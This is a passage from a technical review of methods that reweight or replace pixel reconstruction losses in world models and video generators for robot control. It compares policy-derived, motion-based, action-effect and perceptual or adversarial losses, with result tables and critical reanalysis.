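| Hopper Stand | unrelated video | 174 ± 161 | 418 ± 119 | 781 ± 110 |
| Cheetah Run | original | 521 ± 136 | 712 ± 32 | 736 ± 17 |
| Hopper Stand | original | 867 ± 16 | 866 ± 54 | 753 ± 207 |

On Cheetah Run with the action-linked background, Policy-Shaped Prediction more than doubled DreamerV3's return, and the spread is small enough to take the difference seriously. Its return was still well below that of DrQ-v2, whose encoder learns only from the task, without reconstructing images. On Hopper Stand, the mean of 129 comes almost entirely from one successful run out of three. This is weak evidence, though none of the 12 runs with the four competing world-model methods succeeded. With unrelated videos, the method beat DreamerV3 on both tasks, but DreamerPro, a version of Dreamer without image reconstruction, scored higher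 on Hopper Stand, with 562.

Segmentation quality mattered most when the robot's surroundings were hard to make out. Replacing SAM with the smallest version of its successor, SAM 2, made little difference on Cheetah Run. On Hopper Stand with gray videos in the background, it reduced the return from 418 to 187, while the large version of SAM 2 achieved 465. Hutson and colleagues think the small version often failed to separate the platform under the robot from the video behind it. Although nobody has to name the objects, the method still relies on another network to find their boundaries.

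It is also slow to train. The full method processed 5 frames per second, against 19 for DreamerV3 in the same code. Computing the policy's derivatives causes most of the slowdown. The code computes them at all 64 steps of each sequence, but only the current step's derivatives are used for the weights, so a better implementation could recover much of the speed.

### How much the policy's weights contribute

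Hutson and colleagues also tested partial versions of the method on Cheetah Run. "Original" again means the unaltered task.

| Source of weights | Averaged within segments | Action head | Original | Background follows actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | yes | yes | 712 ± 32 | 383 ± 24 |
| Policy | yes | no | 654 ± 44 | 231 ± 59 |
| Policy | no | yes | 742 ± 80 | 188 ± 9 |
| Uniform | no | yes | 674 ± 51 | 324 ± 2 |
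| Policy | no | no | 418 ± 53 | 379 ± 47 |
| Value | no | no | 382 ± 65 | 446 ± 127 |
| Uniform (DreamerV3) | no | no | 521 ± 136 | 158 ± 46 |

The action head contributes more to the gain than one would expect from the method's name. With uniform weights, the head alone raises the return on the action-linked background from 158 to 324, and the segment-averaged weights then add only 59 points. If the weights come first, they add 73 points and the head then adds 152. The head is also unusually well suited to this test, because the background partly reflects the previous action. Hutson and colleagues didn't test the head or the weights alone with unrelated videos, so the head's share of the gain there is unknown.

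The results with raw derivatives show that weights can help without the head. Policy weights without averaging reached 379, about the same as the full method, and value weights had the highest mean, at 446. Both did worse than DreamerV3 on the original task, though DreamerV3's results there vary a lot. A plausible explanation from Hutson and colleagues is that a derivative measures how the action would change if a pixel changed, even if that pixel never does. When the background is always the same, the policy never learns to ignore changes in it, so the derivatives there can be large and put weight on pixels that carry no information. Averaging within segments reduces this problem.

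Raw policy weights and the action head each help a lot on the action-linked background, but their gains do not add up, and together they reach only 188. With three runs per version, it is hard to say why. It is also unclear from the table whether the policy is a better source of weights than the value function. The only comparison between them uses raw derivatives. The value function does better on one task and the policy on the other, and on each task the difference is smaller than the larger of the two spreads. No version combines value weights with segments and the head. The experiments support the full method over DreamerV3, but they suggest that the policy's derivatives account for only part of the improvement, and how much is uncertain.

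### Weights from a finished controller

Learning the policy and the world model together makes the weights unreliable at first, but this problem disappears when the controller is already finished. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025, revised 2026), Geng, Li and colleagues want to prove that a camera-based controller is safe, for example that a car will brake in time from every starting position in a given range. The proof requires a mathematical description of what the camera would show in each situation, so they train a decoder, the Deterministic World Model, to draw the camera image from the physical state, such as a cart's position and the angle of the pole on it. The dynamics come from known equations, so they only need to train the decoder.

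The decoder's images only have to make the controller act as it would on real ones. To find the pixels that matter, Geng and colleagues slide a small square patch across each image, set the pixels under it to zero, which is white in their images, and record how much the controller's action changes. Each pixel's score is the average change over all the patches that cover it. They rescale the scores within each image to run from 0 to 1. With ψᵢ as the rescaled score of pixel i, its weight is

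wᵢ = w_l + (w_h − w_l) · ψᵢ

The least influential pixel in an image gets the low weight w_l and the most influential one the high weight w_h.

Covering a patch makes a large, real change to the image, whereas a derivative measures the effect of an infinitely small one, so the scores are likely to be smoother. The method also doesn't need a segmentation model. But covering a region that is already white changes nothing, so empty regions get the low weight even if an object drawn there by mistake would change the action. And because scores are rescaled within each image, some pixel always gets the full high weight, even when nothing in the image affects the action much.

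The second part of the loss addresses such mistakes directly. With I for the real image, Î for the drawn one and C for the controller, the total is

L = L(weighted image) + λ · ‖C(Î) − C(I)‖²

The added term, the control-consistency loss, penalizes differences between the controller's actions on the two images. The weighted image loss is still necessary because many images lead to the same action, just as many states have the same value in value-aware model learning.

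A saliency-weighted loss can leave large errors in the controller's actions even when the images are accurate. On Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, the decoder trained without the control-consistency loss produced images with a mean squared error of only 0.0023, but the controller's actions on them were off by 0.248 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding the control-consistency loss with λ = 0.1 cut the action error to 0.018, while the image error rose slightly, to 0.0029. The difference between simulated and real trajectories fell from 3.05 to 0.07 percent of the state range. The benefit was smaller on the braking task, where the action error hardly changed, and on CartPole, where it fell by almost two thirds but the trajectories became no more accurate.

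Larger values of λ brought little benefit. At λ = 100, the image error on Mountain Car was about six times what it was at λ = 0, but the action error was only slightly lower than at λ = 1. Geng and colleagues comment that the decoder then fits the controller rather than the camera. A controller that relied on other parts of the image could fail on the decoder's output. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model's accuracy is always relative to a declared set of policies, value functions and outcomes, so on that view fitting one controller is not in itself a defect.

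Geng and colleagues also compared their decoder with a generative adversarial network that takes random numbers as an extra input. Their decoder's image error was 3 to 17 times lower, and its safety bounds were much tighter. Most of the tightening remained when they left out the control-consistency loss, so the improvement comes mainly from the change of decoder. None of these comparisons replaced the saliency weights with uniform ones, so the contribution of the weights is unknown.

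### Weighting moments instead of pixels

A policy can also indicate which moments matter. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *DRILL*, train robot policies inside a video world model and give each recorded transition, from one frame to the next, a single weight:

w = visitation × advantage × confidence

Visitation estimates how often the current policy reaches a given state inside the world model. The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the average of a group of attempts. Confidence is lower where the model is uncertain. The weight multiplies the squared error of the whole predicted frame.

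An action that was worse than average has a negative advantage, which makes the weight negative. Training is then no longer aimed at reducing the error on that transition and can even increase it. Kang and colleagues limit the size of the weights and describe the loss as a guide for the next update, not as a measure of how well the model predicts.

Across five benchmarks, this version had an average success rate of 69.6 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for WMPO, which trains its world model on ordinary pixel error. A second version, which needs more computation, reached 72.5 percent. It works out how a change in the world model would alter the policy's next update, then changes the model so that the updated policy gets more reward in the simulator. The second version's world model had 17 percent higher pixel error than WMPO's, which is good evidence that a model can become more useful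 as its pictures become less accurate. All the tests were in simulation.

Kang and colleagues tested whether the weights have to follow the policy as it learns by computing them once, from an early policy, and then freezing them. On three of the benchmarks, success averaged 58.2 percent for WMPO, 69.2 percent for the weighted version, and 64.9 percent for the version with frozen weights. They conclude that the gain comes from tracking the current policy, but tracking seems to account for only part of it, since the frozen weights kept 6.7 of the 11 points.

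However, DRILL's weights would do little to improve the reconstruction of a small ball. Every pixel in a frame has the same weight, so the ball's share of the frame's error is as small as before. Voelcker and colleagues had raised this objection to earlier proposals for weighting whole data points, arguing that such weights can't distinguish between the parts of a state.

### A second model for the distractors

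Reward can also separate relevant from irrelevant content without any derivatives. In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) observe that reconstruction captures too much and reward prediction too little. For example, a humanoid robot's center of mass can be enough to predict its reward for moving forward, but choosing its next action may require its full pose. They keep reconstruction but divide it between two world models. A task model learns to predict the reward, and a distractor model learns to account for everything else. The policy uses only the task model.

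Each model decodes an image of its own. A small network combines the outputs of both decoders into a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and the final reconstruction is a blend:

x̂ = M · x̂(task) + (1 − M) · x̂(distractor)

The loss still weights every pixel's error equally. But the derivative of the squared error with respect to the task model's image is −2M(x − x̂), so the task decoder gets almost no correction where the mask M is close to 0. The mask therefore acts as a learned pixel weight for the task model.

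Image reconstruction gives no reason for the background to end up in one model and the robot in the other. An adversarial reward term provides it. A small network tries to predict the reward from the distractor model's latent state, and the distractor model learns to make it fail. In full, and with each model also having its own dynamics loss, the objectives are:

L(task) = L(blended image) + L(reward)

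L(distractor) = L(blended image) + λ₁ · L(distractor's own image) − λ₂ · L(reward from distractor)

The λ₁ term makes the distractor model reconstruct the full image on its own, which forces it to record something. Without this term, a distractor model that records nothing would satisfy the adversarial term perfectly, and the task model would have to reconstruct the whole image, which turns the method back into Dreamer. If λ₁ is too large, the distractor model records the whole image and the task model loses information the policy needs. This is most likely early in training, when a nearly random policy collects few rewards and the adversarial term therefore has little signal. Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a large λ₂ and raising λ₁ slowly. One pair of values worked for all six Atari games they tried, but the simulated robots needed different values for different tasks.

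When the balance is right, the method can separate the task from the distractors very well. In a task where the agent has to move a blue block to a goal among blocks of other colors, Dreamer often confused a yellow block with the blue one, while the task model showed only the blue block and the goal. The method also beat Dreamer on all three main tasks with simulated robots in front of driving videos. As intended, the distractor model's latent state predicted the reward about as badly as always guessing the average.

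Task Informed Abstractions' results varied widely in Hutson and colleagues' tests. With unrelated videos, it had a higher mean on Cheetah Run than Policy-Shaped Prediction, at 549 ± 239, but only 201 ± 172 on Hopper Stand. With a background that follows the agent's actions, it scored 200 ± 204 on Cheetah Run and 1 on Hopper Stand. Fu and colleagues themselves expected the method to have trouble when rewards are very sparse, and it did fail on Kim and colleagues' sparse Cartpole task with video backgrounds. The adversarial term keeps information about the current reward out of the distractor model, but the humanoid's pose could still end up there if the reward doesn't depend on it.

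Two methods from 2026 try to get a similar separation with less balancing. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) avoids the second world model. Its agent uses its previous latent state to predict which parts of the next image to keep, then applies the resulting mask to both the encoder's input and the decoder's target. A penalty keeps the mask small, and a network that predicts the agent's action from the masked images keeps it from becoming empty. Policy-Shaped Prediction uses its action head for the opposite purpose, to remove information about the action from the encoder. On six simulated robot tasks with a new random background at every step, TaskSense's average return was 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. On the original backgrounds it was 708, compared with DreamerV3's 777, and most of the gap came from Walker Run (474 compared with 724), so Islam and Huber's claim that the method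 matches DreamerV3 there is too generous. They acknowledge that the features that best predict an action do not always determine long-term reward.

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) keep two streams in *StarWM*, but object that the outcome of training in Task Informed Abstractions depends on a delicate balance between reconstruction, which pushes the shared representation to keep everything, and the other losses, which push content into separate parts. In StarWM, reconstruction errors cannot change the attention map that divides the image. By default, that map learns without any reward, from action prediction and from what stays predictable over time. Adding reward prediction helped it track relevant objects that move without the agent moving them, and this version had the highest overall return across the backgrounds they tested.

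## Motion and the effects of actions set the weights

Every video contains information about motion, even if it has no rewards or object labels. Weights based on motion can also serve many tasks at once. A household robot's world model might have to support hundreds of chores, and weights taken from a policy for opening drawers could be wrong for folding towels. If the camera is fixed, most of the motion comes from the robot and the objects it handles, which matter for nearly every chore.

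A narrower cue than motion is what the agent can change. A planner uses a world model to compare actions, and content that turns out the same whatever the agent does seems unable to make one action better than another. On this view, a world model can safely neglect a tree swaying outside the window, even though the tree moves.

### Extra weight where the picture moves

*MotiF* (Wang, Azadi and colleagues, 2024) weights a video model's loss by optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next. The model animates a still image according to a text description. It doesn't take actions as input, but it has the same trouble with small objects as a world model. In one of the paper's example videos, 97 percent of the pixels stay still, so a model can reach a fairly low loss by repeating the first frame.

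The model is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from compressed video. Its weights therefore apply to positions in the compressed video, each covering a small patch of pixels. A network called RAFT estimates the flow, and a steep curve converts it into a value mᵢ between 0 for still and 1 for moving. With eᵢ as the error at position i, the loss is

L = Σᵢ eᵢ² + λ · Σᵢ (mᵢ eᵢ)² = Σᵢ (1 + λ mᵢ²) eᵢ²

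Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives moving positions a weight of 2 and still ones a weight of about 1. If 3 percent of the positions move, their share of the total weight rises only to 6 percent.

Even with this small shift, human raters preferred the weighted model's video to that of the same model trained without the extra term in 63 percent of cases. The test used 320 pairs of images and texts. When Wang and colleagues inverted the map to put the extra weight on still regions, raters preferred the original method by almost the same margin, so the benefit depends on where the extra weight goes. Raters mostly cited better object motion and a closer match to the text, but they cited overall quality slightly more often in favor of the unweighted model.

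Computing the flow adds processing time before training. At the reported speed of 2.1 videos per second, the million training videos would take one GPU about five and a half days.

*BridgeV2W* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses flow in a separate loss rather than as a pixel weight. Its world model predicts video from a first frame and a series of robot actions. RAFT estimates the flow in both the predicted and the real video, and the loss penalizes differences in its direction and size. A cup of slightly the wrong color that moves correctly adds little to this loss, whereas a flow-weighted image loss would penalize the color error more heavily because the cup is moving. Chen and colleagues give the flow loss a coefficient of 0.05 and add it only after five passes through the data, because the early predicted videos are poor.

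Removing the flow loss reduced the overlap between the predicted and real robot arm from 62.2 to 58.3 percent in familiar scenes and from 44.1 to 39.7 percent in new ones. The full system planned actions for a real arm and succeeded in 18 of 40 trials, compared with 17 for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that maps images and instructions directly to actions. Chen and colleagues did not repeat these trials without the flow loss, so its effect on task success is unknown.

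*Adapting Video Models for Robot Control via Motion-guided Asymmetric Prediction* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on task success. The models in its experiments predict future video and the robot's actions together, and the video prediction is mainly there to improve the actions. In a first experiment, Kim, Sung and colleagues weighted each position by how much the compressed video had changed there since the previous time step. They added a small constant to keep every weight above zero and scaled the weights to average one. This weighting alone improved a simulated humanoid's success at tabletop tasks.

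The full method, MoGAP, adds a second prediction task during training. It puts more noise on moving regions than on still ones and counts errors only in the moving regions, so the model has to infer the motion from its surroundings. Average success on 24 tasks rose from 52.3 to 62.3 percent with one base model and from 38.8 to 47.5 percent with another. Most of the gain depended on the uneven noise. With equal noise everywhere, the second task still put extra loss on the moving regions, but the first model's success rose only to 55.3 percent. Each figure comes from 1,200 trials, so that three-point gain has a standard error of about two points from trial-to-trial variation alone. The evidence that MoGAP helps is good, but the part of the gain that comes from reweighting the loss is small and uncertain.

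### Moving cameras and still obstacles

*DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses motion to select an additional input for an agent built on DreamerV3. The agent compares each frame with the previous one, marks the pixels that changed, widens the marked areas to include their surroundings, and blacks out the rest. A second encoder turns this masked frame into extra numbers for the latent state. The decoder still reconstructs the whole image, and one added loss term compares the changes between consecutive reconstructed frames with the real changes.

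On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with limited practice, the mean score was 156.6 percent of a human's, compared with 125 percent for DreamerV3. In Pong, the score rose from −4 to 20.9, close to the maximum of 21. Scores fell in other games, including Up N Down, where the score dropped from 46,910 to 22,322.

The extra input contributed much more than the extra loss. In tests on four games, removing the extra loss lowered scores by at most 7 percent, while keeping the extra input out of the recurrent network lowered them by 11 to 40 percent. HarmonyDream's learned balancing of the losses brought no improvement in these games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried adding a second decoder that reconstructed the masked frame, which is the closest they came to a motion-weighted reconstruction loss. This lowered the score in Boxing from 93.6 to 71 and in Road Runner from 20,972 to 17,323. They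 attribute the drops to the masks being too coarse to make good targets.

Motion as a cue can miss objects that matter but stay still, such as a chair in a robot's path. In Gopher, one of the games Zhang, Wang and colleagues use, the player protects carrots from a burrowing animal. Because the carrots matter but do not move, they keep the ordinary encoder alongside the new one. A loss that gave still pixels almost no weight would lack that safeguard.

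The second weakness is that a moving camera makes everything in the image move. In Battle Zone, the player looks out from a tank, so turning the tank changes the whole view. DyMoDreamer scored 16,240 there, compared with 20,300 for DreamerV3. Comparing each frame with an average of recent frames, instead of only the previous one, raised the score to 20,351, about the same as DreamerV3, which uses no motion cue.

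When motion sets the loss weights, the effect of camera shake depends on how the method measures motion. If the whole picture shifts sideways, optical flow is about the same everywhere, so every position gets the same weight and the emphasis disappears. Frame differences do more harm because a small shift changes a pixel in proportion to how sharply the brightness varies around it, so a patterned carpet gets more weight than a smooth cup. The extra weight then goes to detailed background, which the plain loss already emphasizes too much.

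### Weights from the effects of actions

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the camera-shake objection in *CAER*, which stands for Causal Action Effect Reweighting, and propose to weight what the action governs instead of what moves. Their method trains a video generator to predict future frames from a first frame, an instruction and a series of actions. Like MotiF's model, the generator learns by removing noise. If z is the real compressed video, ε is random noise and τ is the noise level, the network receives

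z_τ = (1 − τ) · z + τ · ε

and predicts v = ε − z. Subtracting τ times this prediction from z_τ gives an estimate of the clean video. An error in v is therefore proportional to an error in the reconstructed video, and weighting one also weights the other.

Training then works as follows:

1. In a random 10 percent of the training clips, the method removes the action and gives every position a weight of 1. The network thereby learns to predict without knowing the action.
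2. For each of the other clips, it mixes the real video and noise in equal parts and runs the network twice on the same mixture, once with the action and once without.
3. The size of the difference between the two predictions at position i is the effect Sᵢ. Because both runs share the same noise, the noise cannot cause the difference.
4. Dividing each effect by the clip's average gives unit-mean weights, ρᵢ = Sᵢ / mean(S).
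5. The method multiplies the ordinary training error at each position by ρᵢ.

Suppose a clip has four positions with effects of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The average effect is 1, so the weights are also 0, 0, 1 and 3. Over the whole of training, 90 percent of clips use these weights and 10 percent use a weight of 1 everywhere, so the average weight is

0.9 · ρᵢ + 0.1

or 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 and 2.8. These still average one. The floor matters because a position that wrongly got zero weight in every clip could never be corrected, whereas a position with too much weight only wastes part of each update.

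Policy-Shaped Prediction uses the same formula but applies it in every update. Here, the first two positions get no weight in nine clips out of ten and full weight in the tenth, when the network has no information about the action.

### When moving the weights helps

Fang and colleagues derive a condition under which their weights reduce errors in the action-dependent part of the video faster than uniform weights with the same total. Let J be the average error over the positions where the action noticeably changes the prediction. Let aᵢ be the rate at which a small training step on position i's error alone would reduce J. A step of size η then reduces J by about η · mean(aᵢ) with uniform weights and by η · mean(ρᵢaᵢ) with the new ones. Since the weights average one, the difference between the two is

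η · [mean(ρᵢaᵢ) − mean(ρᵢ) · mean(aᵢ)] = η · Cov(ρᵢ, aᵢ)

The new weights are better when this covariance is positive, meaning that high weights tend to fall on positions where training helps most.

In the example, suppose the values of aᵢ are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.5 with uniform weights and 1 with the new weights, so the error falls twice as fast with the new weights. If the network has already learned the fourth position and the values are 0, 0, 2 and 0, both means are 0.5 and the new weights don't help.

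The second case could be common late in training, because Sᵢ measures how much a prediction depends on the action, not how wrong it is. As the network improves, Sᵢ approaches the true size of the action's effect instead of shrinking to zero. A robot arm that the model already predicts well therefore keeps its high weight, which leaves less weight for everything else. The result also applies only to one small step of plain gradient descent, and J counts only the positions that depend on the action, which may not be the positions a task needs.

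*IMPACT* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later method from an overlapping group, does take the current error into account. A small language model picks out the manipulated object from the instruction, for example "blue bowl". The method then finds candidate regions from the video generator's attention to those words and gives more weight to regions with larger errors. Weights range from 1 to 5 before the method divides them by their average. If a tenth of the positions have a weight of 5 and the rest have 1, the rest have a weight of 0.71 after the division, whereas in Fang and colleagues' method it can be 0.1. IMPACT improved on uniform training for both robot arms and human hands, but it depends on an instruction that names the right object.

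### What "causal" means here

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their effect map is not causal in the sense of do-calculus, the formal rules for reasoning about what would happen if someone intervened. The network's noisy input video contains half of the real future, which already reflects the action. If a blurred gripper is visible next to the cup, the network can partly infer the action without being given it. The map therefore measures how much knowing the action adds to a blurred view of its result, not how the result would have differed if the robot had done something else.

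Without the action, the network still has the first frame and the instruction, so it predicts what the robot usually does in that situation, not a robot standing still. If every recording with the instruction "pick up the bowl" contains nearly the same movement, the network can predict that movement without the action, and the predictions with and without the action will agree. The measured effect at the bowl would then be small, even though the action determines whether the bowl moves. Recordings of expert demonstrations seem especially prone to this because they tend to be alike.

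The weights also depend on the future the network is trained to predict, which can bias the prediction, as a weight that follows a ball does. Fang and colleagues show that this bias equals the covariance between the weight and the target, divided by the average weight. They argue that it should be small because the map doesn't depend on the sign of the difference and uses separate noise, but they don't measure it.

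### Better video, but no test of task success

Fang and colleagues compared their weights with uniform ones in four settings, using the same starting network, data and number of training steps. Higher scores are better.

| Setting | What the action specifies | Uniform weights | Effect weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | movements of a simulated arm | 57.66 | 61.79 |
| RoboTwin | movements of two simulated arms | 62.35 | 63.13 |
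| Camera control | path of the camera | 0.6412 | 0.6614 |
| PoseAnything | poses of a moving figure | 0.7422 | 0.7746 |

All four overall scores rose, but the individual metrics do not fit the explanation that the model learned the effects of actions better. On LIBERO, more than three quarters of the gain came from three metrics of content consistency across frames. On RoboTwin, at least 7 of the 15 metrics fell, including trajectory accuracy (from 0.278 to 0.261) and instruction following (from 0.693 to 0.686). In camera control, the gain came almost entirely from better consistency and color temperature, while one metric for following the commanded path fell from 0.621 to 0.547. On PoseAnything, background consistency, motion smoothness and aesthetic quality fell slightly.

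None of these results measures task success. Fang and colleagues set out to test whether the gains would extend beyond appearance to task success, but report only scores for generated videos. Their benchmark for LIBERO and RoboTwin, *WorldArena* (2026), has separate tests of how useful a world model is. Its successor, *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), lists them as generating training data, evaluating policies and planning actions. The effect-weighted models have no reported results on any of the three.

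Uniform weights often performed better at the earliest checkpoints, but the effect weights overtook them later. Fang and colleagues attribute the early lead to uniform weights quickly reducing the many easy background errors, which improves scores on appearance benchmarks. The comparison also matches the two methods by number of steps rather than computing time. The two extra forward passes increase the compute per step by roughly 60 percent, if a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

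The results are also sensitive to the share of clips without the action and to the noise level at which the method measures effects.

| Clips without the action | Noise level | RoboTwin | Camera control |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform weights | – | 62.35 | 0.6412 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 63.13 | 0.6614 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 62.83 | 0.5447 |
| 15% | 0.50 | 61.91 | 0.5797 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 61.40 | 0.5470 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 61.09 | 0.5652 |
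| 10% | 0.75 | 62.27 | 0.6167 |

Fang and colleagues recommend the second row. In camera control, every other combination did worse than uniform weights, most by a wide margin. On RoboTwin, four of the five did worse than uniform weights. The recommended settings did best on the same benchmarks that supply the main results, and the tables don't show how much results vary across training runs. The small gain on RoboTwin could easily be luck. Someone applying the method to a new problem should expect to tune it.

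### Attention trained by predicting the action

TaskSense, whose agent learns which parts of the image to keep, reports results on task success. Its attention map divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid and gives each cell a value between 0 and 1. The network that predicts the agent's action receives only the difference between the encoder's features for two consecutive frames, so the map favors cells whose content changes with the action. In the simulated cheetah, the map kept the legs and suppressed the torso and background.

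Islam and Huber tested what each part contributes on two tasks with distracting backgrounds. Returns dropped substantially when they either removed the action prediction or replaced random sampling of the attention map with fixed values. Returns dropped less when the decoder had to reconstruct the full image instead of the attended regions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from filtering the input rather than from changing what the decoder reconstructs.

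The returns for each task, averaged over five training runs, show where the method improves performance and where it reduces it.

| Task | Clean, DreamerV3 | Clean, TaskSense | Distracting, DreamerV3 | Distracting, TaskSense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 849 | 865 | 125 | 140 |
| Cheetah Run | 885 | 755 | 267 | 402 |
| Hopper Hop | 266 | 221 | 1 | 2 |
| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 966 | 972 |
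| Walker Walk | 963 | 959 | 738 | 894 |
| Walker Run | 724 | 474 | 286 | 531 |
| Mean | 777 | 708 | 397 | 490 |

With distractors, nearly all of the gain comes from Cheetah Run, Walker Walk and Walker Run. On the clean versions, TaskSense performed about as well as DreamerV3 on three of the six tasks, but its returns on the other three were 15 to 35 percent lower. On Walker Run, TaskSense did better with distractors than without them, which suggests that something other than lost detail lowered its return on the clean version, or that returns vary a lot between runs.

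The distractors were also unusually easy to separate from the agent because the random backgrounds were unrelated to its actions. A background that depends on the agent's actions, like the one Hutson and colleagues built, would be harder to exclude because it helps predict those actions but is useless for the task.

### Things that matter but do not respond

The opposite error is more serious, because it affects ordinary tasks. Let c be the part of a scene that the agent's actions change and u the part that they don't. If the reward is a sum f(c) + g(u), then u adds the same amount whatever the agent does, and a planner can ignore it. But if the reward depends on the relation between c and u, the planner needs both. In Pong, the paddle belongs to c and the approaching ball to u. The player cannot change the ball's path until the ball reaches the paddle, but needs to know where it is heading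 to decide whether to move up or down. The same applies to a traffic light, a pedestrian or a mark on the floor showing where a robot should put a box.

TaskSense's six tasks are all of the first kind. They reward the simulated body for its own posture or speed, and no outside object matters except the ground, so they could not have exposed this error. Fang and colleagues' robot tasks include outside objects, but an object gets a high weight only if the action affects it within the 17-frame clip. In a Pong clip that includes the hit, the ball would get a high weight after it bounces off the paddle but a low one while it approaches, when the player has to decide.

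Weighting pixels by motion would emphasize the approaching ball but not the mark on the floor. Combining motion with the effects of actions would cover more cases, but an object that neither moves nor responds to the agent can still determine which action is right, and identifying such an object requires some knowledge of the task.

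## Perceptual and adversarial losses let another network judge the picture

Perceptual and adversarial losses replace squared error, whereas pixel weights only change how much each pixel's error counts. The strongest argument for them is that squared error compares images badly everywhere, even on the objects that matter, so giving those objects more weight doesn't fix the problem. These losses instead use a second neural network, which either compares the reconstruction with the real image or estimates whether an image is real. They don't need marked objects, rewards or motion estimates.

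### Why pixel weights cannot repair squared error

In this example, the real image is a row of five pixels with a bright line in the middle: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The table shows the squared error for three wrong predictions. It also compares their sharpest step, the largest change in brightness between neighboring pixels, with that of the real row, which is 1. The sharpest step is a crude stand-in for the features that a neural network computes.

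| Prediction | Pixels | Squared error | Sharpest step | Squared difference in sharpest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp line, one pixel off | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Line blurred over three pixels | 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 0.67 | ⅓ | 0.44 |
| No line | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The blurred line has the lowest squared error, followed by the prediction with no line and then the sharp but shifted line. A model that is unsure of the line's position therefore does better to blur it or leave it out than to risk drawing it one pixel off. Giving all five pixels a weight of 1,000 multiplies every error by 1,000 and leaves the order unchanged. Giving a high weight w only to the pixel on the real line also leaves the order unchanged, with errors of w + 1 for the shifted line, w for the missing one and about 0.44w + 0.22 for the blurred one.

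The sharpest step ranks the shifted line best and the missing line worst, but it gives the shifted line the same score as a correct one, and a gripper closing on a thin handle may need that pixel of accuracy. Adding the two measures, with a coefficient λ on the second, solves both problems. The shifted line has an error of 2 and the blurred line 0.67 + 0.44λ. When λ is above 3, the shifted line beats the blurred one, and a correctly placed line still beats both.

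### Distances between features

A perceptual loss measures the distance between two images' features in a pretrained network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced the version that many world models use, called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It passes both images through a network such as VGG or AlexNet, which learned to classify photographs, and collects the features at several layers. At each position in each layer, it scales the list of features to length one. With yₗₚ as the scaled features of the real image at layer l and position p, and ŷₗₚ as those of the redrawn image, the distance is

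d(x, x̂) = Σₗ (1/Pₗ) Σₚ ‖ aₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − ŷₗₚ) ‖²

Here Pₗ is the number of positions in layer l, and aₗ holds one weight for each feature type in that layer. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each feature's difference by that feature's weight.

The weights are fitted to human judgments. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. People took about three seconds per answer. For VGG, the fit sets 1,472 weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

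Averaged over six test sets, people's answers were 73.9 percent consistent. Squared error agreed with them 63.2 percent of the time, and three classification networks agreed 67 to 69 percent of the time before any fitting to human judgments. On images from real image-processing algorithms, that fitting added 0.3 to 1.5 points. Most of what LPIPS measures therefore comes from the network's original training on photographs.

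How a perceptual loss reweights an image is easiest to see for a small error e = x̂ − x. The distance is then approximately

d(x, x̂) ≈ Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ eᵢ eⱼ

where M depends on the real image and on the judging network. In the plain squared error, Mᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Pixel weights replace those ones with wᵢ. A perceptual loss also fills in the entries for pairs of different pixels, so the penalty depends on the pattern that the errors form. Errors that together erase an edge or smooth out a texture can cost far more than errors of the same size that form no such pattern.

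Squared error gives little weight to faint objects or small ones, and LPIPS helps more with the faint ones. It scales the features to length one, which makes contrast matter less because a faint edge can produce nearly the same scaled features as a strong one. But it also averages over positions, so area still counts. In a 64 by 64 frame, a four-pixel ball changes only a small share of the positions in VGG's first layers. The last layer that LPIPS uses has just 4 by 4 positions, so the ball can affect a larger share there, but only if the layer responds to something so small.

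A network trained on photographs also has no information about the task. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. The answer is the red square for a robot that sorts by color and the blue circle for one that sorts by shape. They also found that networks whose features agreed better with human judgments tended to be better at classifying photographs, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.36 for detecting objects, which requires finding where they are. This is a further reason for caution when an agent needs an object's location, such as that of a ball it has to hit.

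### The vanishing ears

An adversarial loss comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones while the first network learns to generate them. Unlike the adversarial action head in Policy-Shaped Prediction, which works on the encoder's output, the discriminator receives images. Let D(x) be its estimate of the probability that image x is real, let G be the network that generates x̂, and let E stand for an average over images. The two networks then compete over one quantity:

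min over G, max over D:  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂))]

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones. The generator lowers it by producing images that get high probabilities. In practice, the generator often maximizes log D(x̂) instead, because that gives a stronger correction when its images are easy to spot as generated (about a hundred times stronger at D(x̂) = 0.01).

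The pixel weights implied by an adversarial loss change during training. The largest corrections go to the pixels where a change would most increase the discriminator's score, D(x̂). If generated faces lack ears, the discriminator can use that to identify them, so the corrections go to the ears. Once the ears look right, they no longer help distinguish real from generated images, and the corrections shift to another flaw.

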